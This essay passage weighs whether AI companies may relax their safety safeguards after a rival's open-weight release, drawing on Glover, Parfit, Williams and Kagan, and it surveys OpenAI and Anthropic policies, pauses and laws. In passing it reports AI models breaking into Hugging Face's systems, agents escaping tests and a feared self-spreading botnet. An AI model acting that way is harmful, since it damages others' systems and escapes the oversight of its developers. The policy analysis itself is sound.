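The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation in Glover, 2003). He separates the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none.

Glover tests the claim that one person's act makes very little difference by imagining 100 unarmed villagers eating lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts, and this time each takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, although the villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm it adds to. Each bandit has taken 100 beans, so he has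 done as much harm as if he had stolen one whole meal.

By the same reasoning, if several companies each loosened a filter slightly and attacks became more common, none could excuse itself by saying its contribution was undetectable. But the bandits are certain to do a little harm to each of many people, whereas a weaker filter creates a small chance of terrible harm to a few people or to thousands.

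In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thinks it is a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are very high or when people run the risk many times. A nuclear engineer who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people causes one death on average. Likewise, if loosening a safeguard raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one in 10,000, it would cause an average of one death a year. A company that called this risk "almost nothing" would be considering only the probability and ignoring the number of deaths.

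Glover takes more seriously the claim that one's own act makes no difference. His main example is a scientist who accepts work on chemical weapons because someone else will do it otherwise. Glover thinks that asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the scientist, because a full description of the act includes the fact that someone else would take the job. If every scientist in exactly that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if they all refused.

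Glover thinks an act's side effects usually defeat the excuse. The scientist could do something more useful instead, and refusing might make weapons research less respectable. Some side effects reinforce themselves in what he calls a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. If the side effects are too weak to matter, he accepts the excuse.

A leading AI company's decisions would rarely have only a weak effect on others, since its competitors and regulators watch what it does. Glover adds that people who act on the excuse should sometimes keep quiet about it, so that others don't apply it badly. OpenAI's relaxation clause requires the company to announce any adjustment. An announcement makes a spiral of weakening safeguards more likely, but outsiders could hardly check the excuse without hearing about it.

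### Harms that would have happened anyway

In the simplest of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment. His death is overdetermined, meaning that either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, given what the other does, so judging each act separately would clear them both. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

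This seems to condemn a company that offers an unguarded model when another is already available. However, Parfit limits the harmful group to the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. He gives two cases in which X tricks a man into drinking a deadly poison, and Y kills the man painlessly before it takes effect. In one case, Y would have killed him anyway, so the man would have lived only if both had acted differently, and both are to blame. In the other, Y acts only because the man is already dying, and killing him is an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else. The man would have lived if X alone had acted differently, so Parfit concludes that X is the real murderer and that Y does what he ought to do.

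A company that relaxes its safeguards only because of a rival's release resembles the Y who saves someone, and under Parfit's test, the rival alone is to blame for the overdetermined harm. A company that had been looking for a pretext is closer to the Y who would have killed the man anyway. The company also needs a good enough reason to relax its safeguards. Y acts to save a life, but the company might gain only some staff time and a few customers.

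The comparison also fits badly because Parfit's cases have a single victim who will die whatever Y does, whereas two AI models may reach different attackers, who choose different victims. In the earlier example where only 40% of attackers could use the open model, the company's safeguards still prevented 3.4 successful attacks a year. The rival's release did not make those attacks inevitable, so it does not excuse the company for allowing them.

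Parfit also imagines people filling a water cart for wounded men in a desert. Someone who arrives when the cart is full has no reason to add a pint, since it would only make a pint overflow. A defender of relaxation clauses could compare a safeguard to that extra pint once a free model is available. The comparison holds if every attacker the safeguard blocks can do equally well with the free model. If the safeguard still stops some attacks, it is more like a pint poured into a cart with room left.

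Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that, judged by all the facts, the two killers act wrongly together although neither does so individually. He would still blame a killer who didn't know about the other and meant to cause a death. He also thought that people should hold back if there is any chance that enough others will do the same, provided that trying does no harm. There is some chance that a rival will add safeguards to a model it hosts, but none once it has published that model's weights.

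### George the chemist

Bernard Williams gives a different example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife's job supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, another chemist will take the job and pursue the research more eagerly.

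Williams thinks a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should accept. He doubts this and objects that utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

Even the utilitarian argument is weaker for an AI company than for George. George keeps the keener chemist out of the laboratory by taking the job, which may slow the research. When a company loosens its filter, the other developer's model has already been released and remains available, so attackers have two models to choose from instead of one.

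George's position is more like that of a company that keeps training because less careful developers would lead the field if it paused. But George's laboratory has only one post, so taking it keeps someone else out, whereas a company that keeps training leaves its rivals free to continue and may make them go faster.

Williams dismisses the worry that George might set a bad precedent, on the grounds that George is not a sufficiently public figure. A leading AI company is public enough to set one. Williams also notes that people often follow a precedent in situations that differ from the original. If one company loosened the safeguards on an old model that a free model had already matched, another company might cite that decision when loosening the safeguards on a much stronger model.

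### The difference an act might make

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) argues that when people say their acts make no difference, they often mean only that their acts probably make no difference. Kagan's example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens raised and killed, but one in 25 leads to an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many have been sold therefore causes, on average, one extra chicken to suffer.

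If one of *n* similar acts triggers a total harm *B*, and each is equally likely to be the trigger, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*. Kagan condemns the act if its expected harm is greater than the good it does.

He then imagines a light above the counter that is green when a purchase will have no effect and yellow when the next one will trigger an order. An open release gives a company some of this information. The light is green for an attacker who already has an equally good free model and yellow for one who would give up after a refusal. The company cannot tell which kind is using its service, so it has to estimate how many there are of each.

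The philosopher Julia Nefsky challenged Kagan's solution in a 2011 reply, and *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls his approach untenable for the reasons she gives. The hardest cases for him are those with no trigger, such as Parfit's example of a thousand torturers who each add an imperceptible amount to the pain of a thousand victims and together cause agony. Kagan accepts that such cases need a more complicated argument than one based on expected harm alone.

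AI misuse is mostly easier to handle than imperceptible pain, because a particular attack either succeeds or fails. A company can therefore judge a weaker safeguard by its expected harm without first settling the dispute about such pain. Nefsky's own proposal may matter more here. She argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without being able to make a difference to it. If so, an unguarded model might help cause a wave of attacks that would have been just as large without it. That claim would be hard to defend, though, if every attacker already had an equally good model.

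A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would weigh the expected extra attacks against the benefits to legitimate users and the time staff could spend on better protections, and would also consider the effect on other companies. If the benefits were greater, the company would have a duty to relax its safeguards, just as Y ought to save the other person in Parfit's case.

### Helping people do wrong

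Someone who believes in a duty not to assist wrongdoing would object that no one is entitled to help a murderer just because the murderer can get help elsewhere. Glover discusses a similar view, which he names after the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world but not through him. Glover rejects it because people who refuse on these grounds may avoid doing wrong themselves but leave others worse off.

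That reply is strongest when people will die if someone refuses. In another of Williams's cases, a traveller named Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting one himself, and if he refuses, soldiers will kill all 20. An AI company does much less harm by keeping a biology filter. The filter inconveniences some researchers, who may be able to use the free model instead, so Glover's objection to clean hands has little force here.

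Williams also says that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. A company could not truthfully say this about a rival's release either, because it could keep its filter and accept losing some customers.

A duty not to assist wrongdoing can't forbid supplying everything a wrongdoer might use, or shops could not sell knives. In most versions, the duty is stronger when the help is specific and the bad purpose is clear. A defender of the duty would tell the company to keep refusing someone who plainly wants to make a pathogen, even if the refusal achieved nothing, but could accept a looser filter on general microbiology questions, which come mostly from students and researchers.

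### What a promise adds

A company that has publicly promised to keep a safeguard has a reason to keep it regardless of how many attacks it prevents. Governments may have delayed regulation, and employees may have joined the company, because of the promise. A rival's release cannot cancel the company's obligation to them, because they are not responsible for the rival's conduct and have not agreed to free the company from its promise. If the company simply amends its policy, it excuses itself without their agreement.

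Promises can still lapse when they no longer serve a purpose. Someone who has promised to water a neighbour's plants may stop if a frost kills them all. A filter that no longer protects anybody is a similar case. But a filter that retains a fifth of its value, as in the example where every attacker could switch, is more like a garden where some plants have survived. Someone who holds that promises bind would expect the company to keep that filter, even if a consequentialist thought dropping it would do slightly more good.

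Consequentialists care about promises too, but because of what happens when people break them. Williams ridicules the idea that one lie makes everybody less disposed to tell the truth. But a prominent company's broken safety promise could more plausibly have wide effects, because it would give governments good reason to trust the next such promise less.

### Writing the exception into the promise

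If a company's promise includes an exception for a rival's release, the company can use the exception without breaking its word, as long as it meets every condition it set. Under its own clause, OpenAI would break its promise if it relaxed its safeguards without rigorously confirming what the other developer had done, even if the other model turned out to be very dangerous.

A conditional promise is not dishonourable in itself. Parfit describes an agreement in which each person promises to do their share if everyone else makes the same promise. Everyone has a motive to join, because the agreement cannot take effect without them, and nobody breaks their word if it never does. A relaxation clause is different because an outsider's conduct weakens a company promise that is already in force and that people may be relying on.

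The exception also has to be as clear to the public as the promise. Anthropic put its old exception in a footnote to what it presented as a public commitment. If Anthropic had used that exception, a reader who relied on the commitment could fairly have complained.

Even if a company's commitment includes a clear exception, the exception determines only whether the company has kept its word. If a shopkeeper promises not to sell poison to murderers unless another shop does, the other shop's sales don't give him the right to sell it to them. A consequentialist would still expect the company to justify the extra harm, and someone who believes in a duty not to assist attackers would expect it to justify helping them.

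Adopting the exception can itself be wrong. In his 1988 draft, Parfit considers two killers who agree beforehand that both will shoot. Their victim's death is overdetermined when they fire, but not when they make the agreement, and by agreeing each makes the other more likely to shoot. Two careful companies could do something similar if each wrote a clause that made the other more willing to relax its safeguards. This worry is smaller when the trigger is a non-signatory's release, because that developer would probably publish its model anyway. The worry is greater if the company helped bring about the release, for instance by supplying the other developer with technology. OpenAI's clause sets no condition to prevent that.

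## What developers have done, and what limits them

Since OpenAI adopted its relaxation clause in April 2025, open-weight models have become far better at cyberattacks. Critics feared that such releases would give careful companies an excuse to lower their safeguards. Defenders of the clauses doubted that any company could hold back for long while its rivals did not. Neither prediction has been entirely right. Anthropic cited its rivals when it weakened a promise about future models, but in the best-known decisions about current models, both it and OpenAI added protections or waited.

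### Whether anyone has used the exceptions

OpenAI has to acknowledge any adjustment it makes under its clause, so any use of the clause should be publicly visible. Its most obvious opportunity to use the clause came on August 7, 2026, when it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company planned to expand its testing, tighten security and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

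OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for Astra's release, though it could have cited Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that summer with weak cyber safeguards, as a reason to guard Astra less strictly. This required little restraint, because Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models and could hardly have justified weaker protection for a model at the Critical level.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, as its framework required. He did not mention that the framework contains an exception.

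None of this rules out a smaller adjustment. OpenAI could have acknowledged one in a system card, the long safety document it publishes with a new model. It could also have taken a rival's model into account under section 4.2, which does not require a separate announcement.

Anthropic's equivalent would be a Risk Report that justified going ahead mainly on the grounds that the company's own systems added little risk. Explicit approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the sign that marginal risk had played a major role in a report. Williams and Freund described this approval rule in the weeks after Anthropic introduced it, but mentioned no case in which it had applied. Anthropic has published at least one report since then, a redacted one in August 2026.

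### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's exception for careless rivals was very narrow at first. Under its first policy, in 2023, it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund explain that the second version broadened this exception into the footnote on rivals that crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. If Anthropic used the footnote, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

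Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on February 24, 2026, so it no longer needed an exception to that commitment. The earlier policy set strict requirements that Anthropic could lower if its rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with looser requirements and tightens them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

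Several protections became less certain as a result. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also removed its threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, along with its promise to make an affirmative case, once a model reached that threshold, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It dropped references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as under assessment. Six weeks later, Anthropic still limited Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source projects because of its hacking ability, which suggests that a company can take precautions against a danger its framework barely covers.

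Anthropic weakened a promise in February because it expected careless rivals, not in response to any rival's release. It said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, had not yet happened, and it kept all its existing safeguards. Stricter rules about which releases count as triggers would therefore not have prevented the change.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably after studying the Risk Reports and a new public roadmap of safety goals. But they doubted that a report admitting to high risk would alarm governments as much as a pause would. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for the most capable models.

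Their main worry was that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might weaken them too without becoming more transparent in return. By June, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. This is consistent with imitation, but OpenAI had adopted its relaxation clause ten months before Anthropic's change, so the influence may have run in both directions.

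Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was harsher, although he preferred an open retreat to a silent one. He pointed out that the old exception applied only when another developer had reached a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic was now willing to reach one first. He also thought people had relied on the promise. He quoted Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. He also reprinted an exchange in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic rebuked someone for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause.

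Habryka nevertheless considered the old policy unworkable. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had misjudged how much regulation and coordination there would be by 2026, and was looking for commitments that would have more effect in these conditions.

Mowshowitz feared that pointing to other companies would become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

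### Pauses and delays

Soon after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed down by pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. The pause came within weeks of a late-July report in Fortune (2026) that experts believed no single company could credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

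OpenAI paused training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run, and many of its Astra workloads were still on hold when it described these measures on August 18. Its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delays to its research. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

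Anthropic followed in November, when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a much smaller effect on the world. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Both assessments could be right, because six weeks can matter a great deal to a company with rivals close behind, even as progress towards dangerous capabilities continues in smaller experiments and at other companies. By the standard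 Mowshowitz set in the spring, the delay was probably costly but hardly extended.

Most of these decisions are weak evidence about relaxation clauses, because another developer's model could not have made the protections redundant. Kimi K3, for example, did not make OpenAI's agents less likely to break out of a test, and it gave OpenAI no reason to release a model that had failed the company's own alignment tests.

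Decisions about misuse are more relevant. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. One estimate from October put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber ability, so attackers could not yet get equivalent help from them. Supporters of all three views could endorse keeping strong safeguards in that situation. The companies have not had as clear a test in which an open-weight model matches their newest one, and they might behave differently in that case.

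### Other reasons for holding back

The Hugging Face break-in probably did more than any framework to encourage this restraint. OpenAI cited the break-in and Astra's cyber ability as the reasons for its August measures. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing the whole industry because of the break-in and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay, but the events of July had clearly shaped his thinking about the pace of development.

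Lawsuits are a less likely explanation for the August pauses. According to the Los Angeles Times, California didn't sue OpenAI until November 16, when it alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI could have expected legal trouble in August, though, because its models had just broken into another firm's systems. CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had been investigating both companies since the summer, which gave each of them a reason to look careful.

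Developers faced conflicting political pressures. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised an open letter supporting open-weight models. Quartz (2026) reports that the debut of Kimi K3 partly prompted the letter, which Microsoft, Meta and Palantir also backed. Google and OpenAI initially held back but later signed, while Anthropic declined. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, suggested that Anthropic was using safety concerns to protect its business from open competitors, which Amodei denied. This pressure made it harder to restrict open models, but it did not require any developer to weaken the safeguards on its closed models.

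By autumn, both companies were also asking for new laws. Amodei said Anthropic's voluntary steps showed that it believed in the principles it wanted Congress to adopt. A company in that position can benefit from a visible delay, even if the delay also makes its models safer.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also wait at less risk than most developers. A company that leads by a few months can delay for six weeks and still be ahead, whereas one that is already behind might lose its remaining customers. Their conduct in 2026 therefore shows that leading companies can hold back for a few weeks after a serious shock, but it is much weaker evidence of what a struggling company would do in a year without one.

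### Proposals for developers who don't join

Amodei's September plan divides safety measures according to whose cooperation they need. The first step is access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic provided on its own and asked governments to require of other frontier companies. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei expects parts of this to need government support because competitors face legal difficulties with some forms of coordination. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it is possible and compliance can be verified.

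The plan relies on the government's power to compel American developers that refuse to join, and on its ability to negotiate with Beijing over Chinese ones while limiting their access to technology. In July, Anthropic had argued for tighter chip controls, partly because they would hamper the training of models not subject to American law. It also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic believes distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

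Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei called instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Such tests could stop a dangerous American open-weight release before it triggered any developer's relaxation clause, but they would do much less about a model that a Chinese company had already put online for download.

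In the November essay, Amodei still considered halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he did not make this conditional on what other developers did. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to restrain China.

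Lifland is less confident. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough without an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible to signal seriousness to China, then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. He too would respond to a non-signatory's conduct, but only after a serious attempt to change it.

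OpenAI's proposals focus on the leading laboratories. Lehane wants mandatory federal rules for the "handful" of well-resourced companies building the most capable systems, and opposes turning these rules into a policy on open weights. He argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, but predicts in the same essay that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. If the rules applied only to whoever was ahead at the time, an open-weight developer six months behind could release a model with dangerous abilities without ever being covered. Rules tied to a fixed level of ability would eventually cover that developer, and Lehane does say that obligations should depend on capabilities and risks. He also wants compatible international standards, including for when development should slow or stop.

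On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further, starting with evidence that people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but does not say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

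OpenAI also argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Common rules would reduce that disadvantage if several laboratories adopted them and applied them consistently. The proposal therefore has the same weakness as any promise that depends on others, unless governments make the rules binding or the participants agree to continue even if a few laboratories do not join.

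### What the law allows

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not list acceptable justifications or require anyone's permission for the change, so a developer could cite a rival's release as its reason.

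The law also affects a company that uses an exception already in its framework. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI announced that it had rigorously confirmed another developer's lack of safeguards when it had barely looked, it could be liable. It would probably not be liable for an honest mistake, because the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. A fine of this size would be small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the publicity might deter it more.

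SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A model's answer could therefore fall outside the definition if a textbook contains similar information, but not if the only other source is another company's open-weight model. California's legislators evidently did not want AI developers to excuse themselves by pointing to one another.

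OpenAI (2026) explains its compliance with the law in the Frontier Governance Framework, but its relaxation clause is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company might therefore be able to weaken its better-known voluntary policy without triggering the 30-day rule, as long as its compliance framework stayed the same. The ban on false statements would still apply to whatever it said about managing catastrophic risk.

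The EU's Code of Practice gives companies less room to cite a rival's conduct as a reason for weaker safeguards. Signatories promise to base decisions about developing, releasing or using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises. Another measure, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), requires them to adopt safeguards that keep the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable throughout its life. This wording suggests that companies should assess the absolute risk from their own model. A company could argue that harm does not stem from its model if attackers could have done the same with another, but this reading is strained when its model was the one that helped them.

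The Code also has a rule on "similarly safe or safer models", which can spare a company some evaluation work if its new model compares well with a reference model. This is a little like DeepSeek's three levels, but the reference model must itself be safe, so a dangerous model without safeguards would not qualify just because it was already available. A company that uses the rule must still keep its model's risks acceptable.

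The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. In Europe, a developer that has not signed the Code, such as DeepSeek, must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. But a recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded, so the Commission has more power over a hosted model with loosened safeguards than over the open release that prompted the change.

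If the outside auditors due under the White House accord by the end of 2026 have access to OpenAI's tests, they could check whether the company had confirmed what another developer had done and whether OpenAI's own safeguards were still stronger. But the accord sets no capability thresholds or minimum level of safeguards. Unless the standards due in January 2027 add them, an auditor might be able to judge a relaxation of safeguards only against the company's own framework, and OpenAI's framework allows such relaxations.
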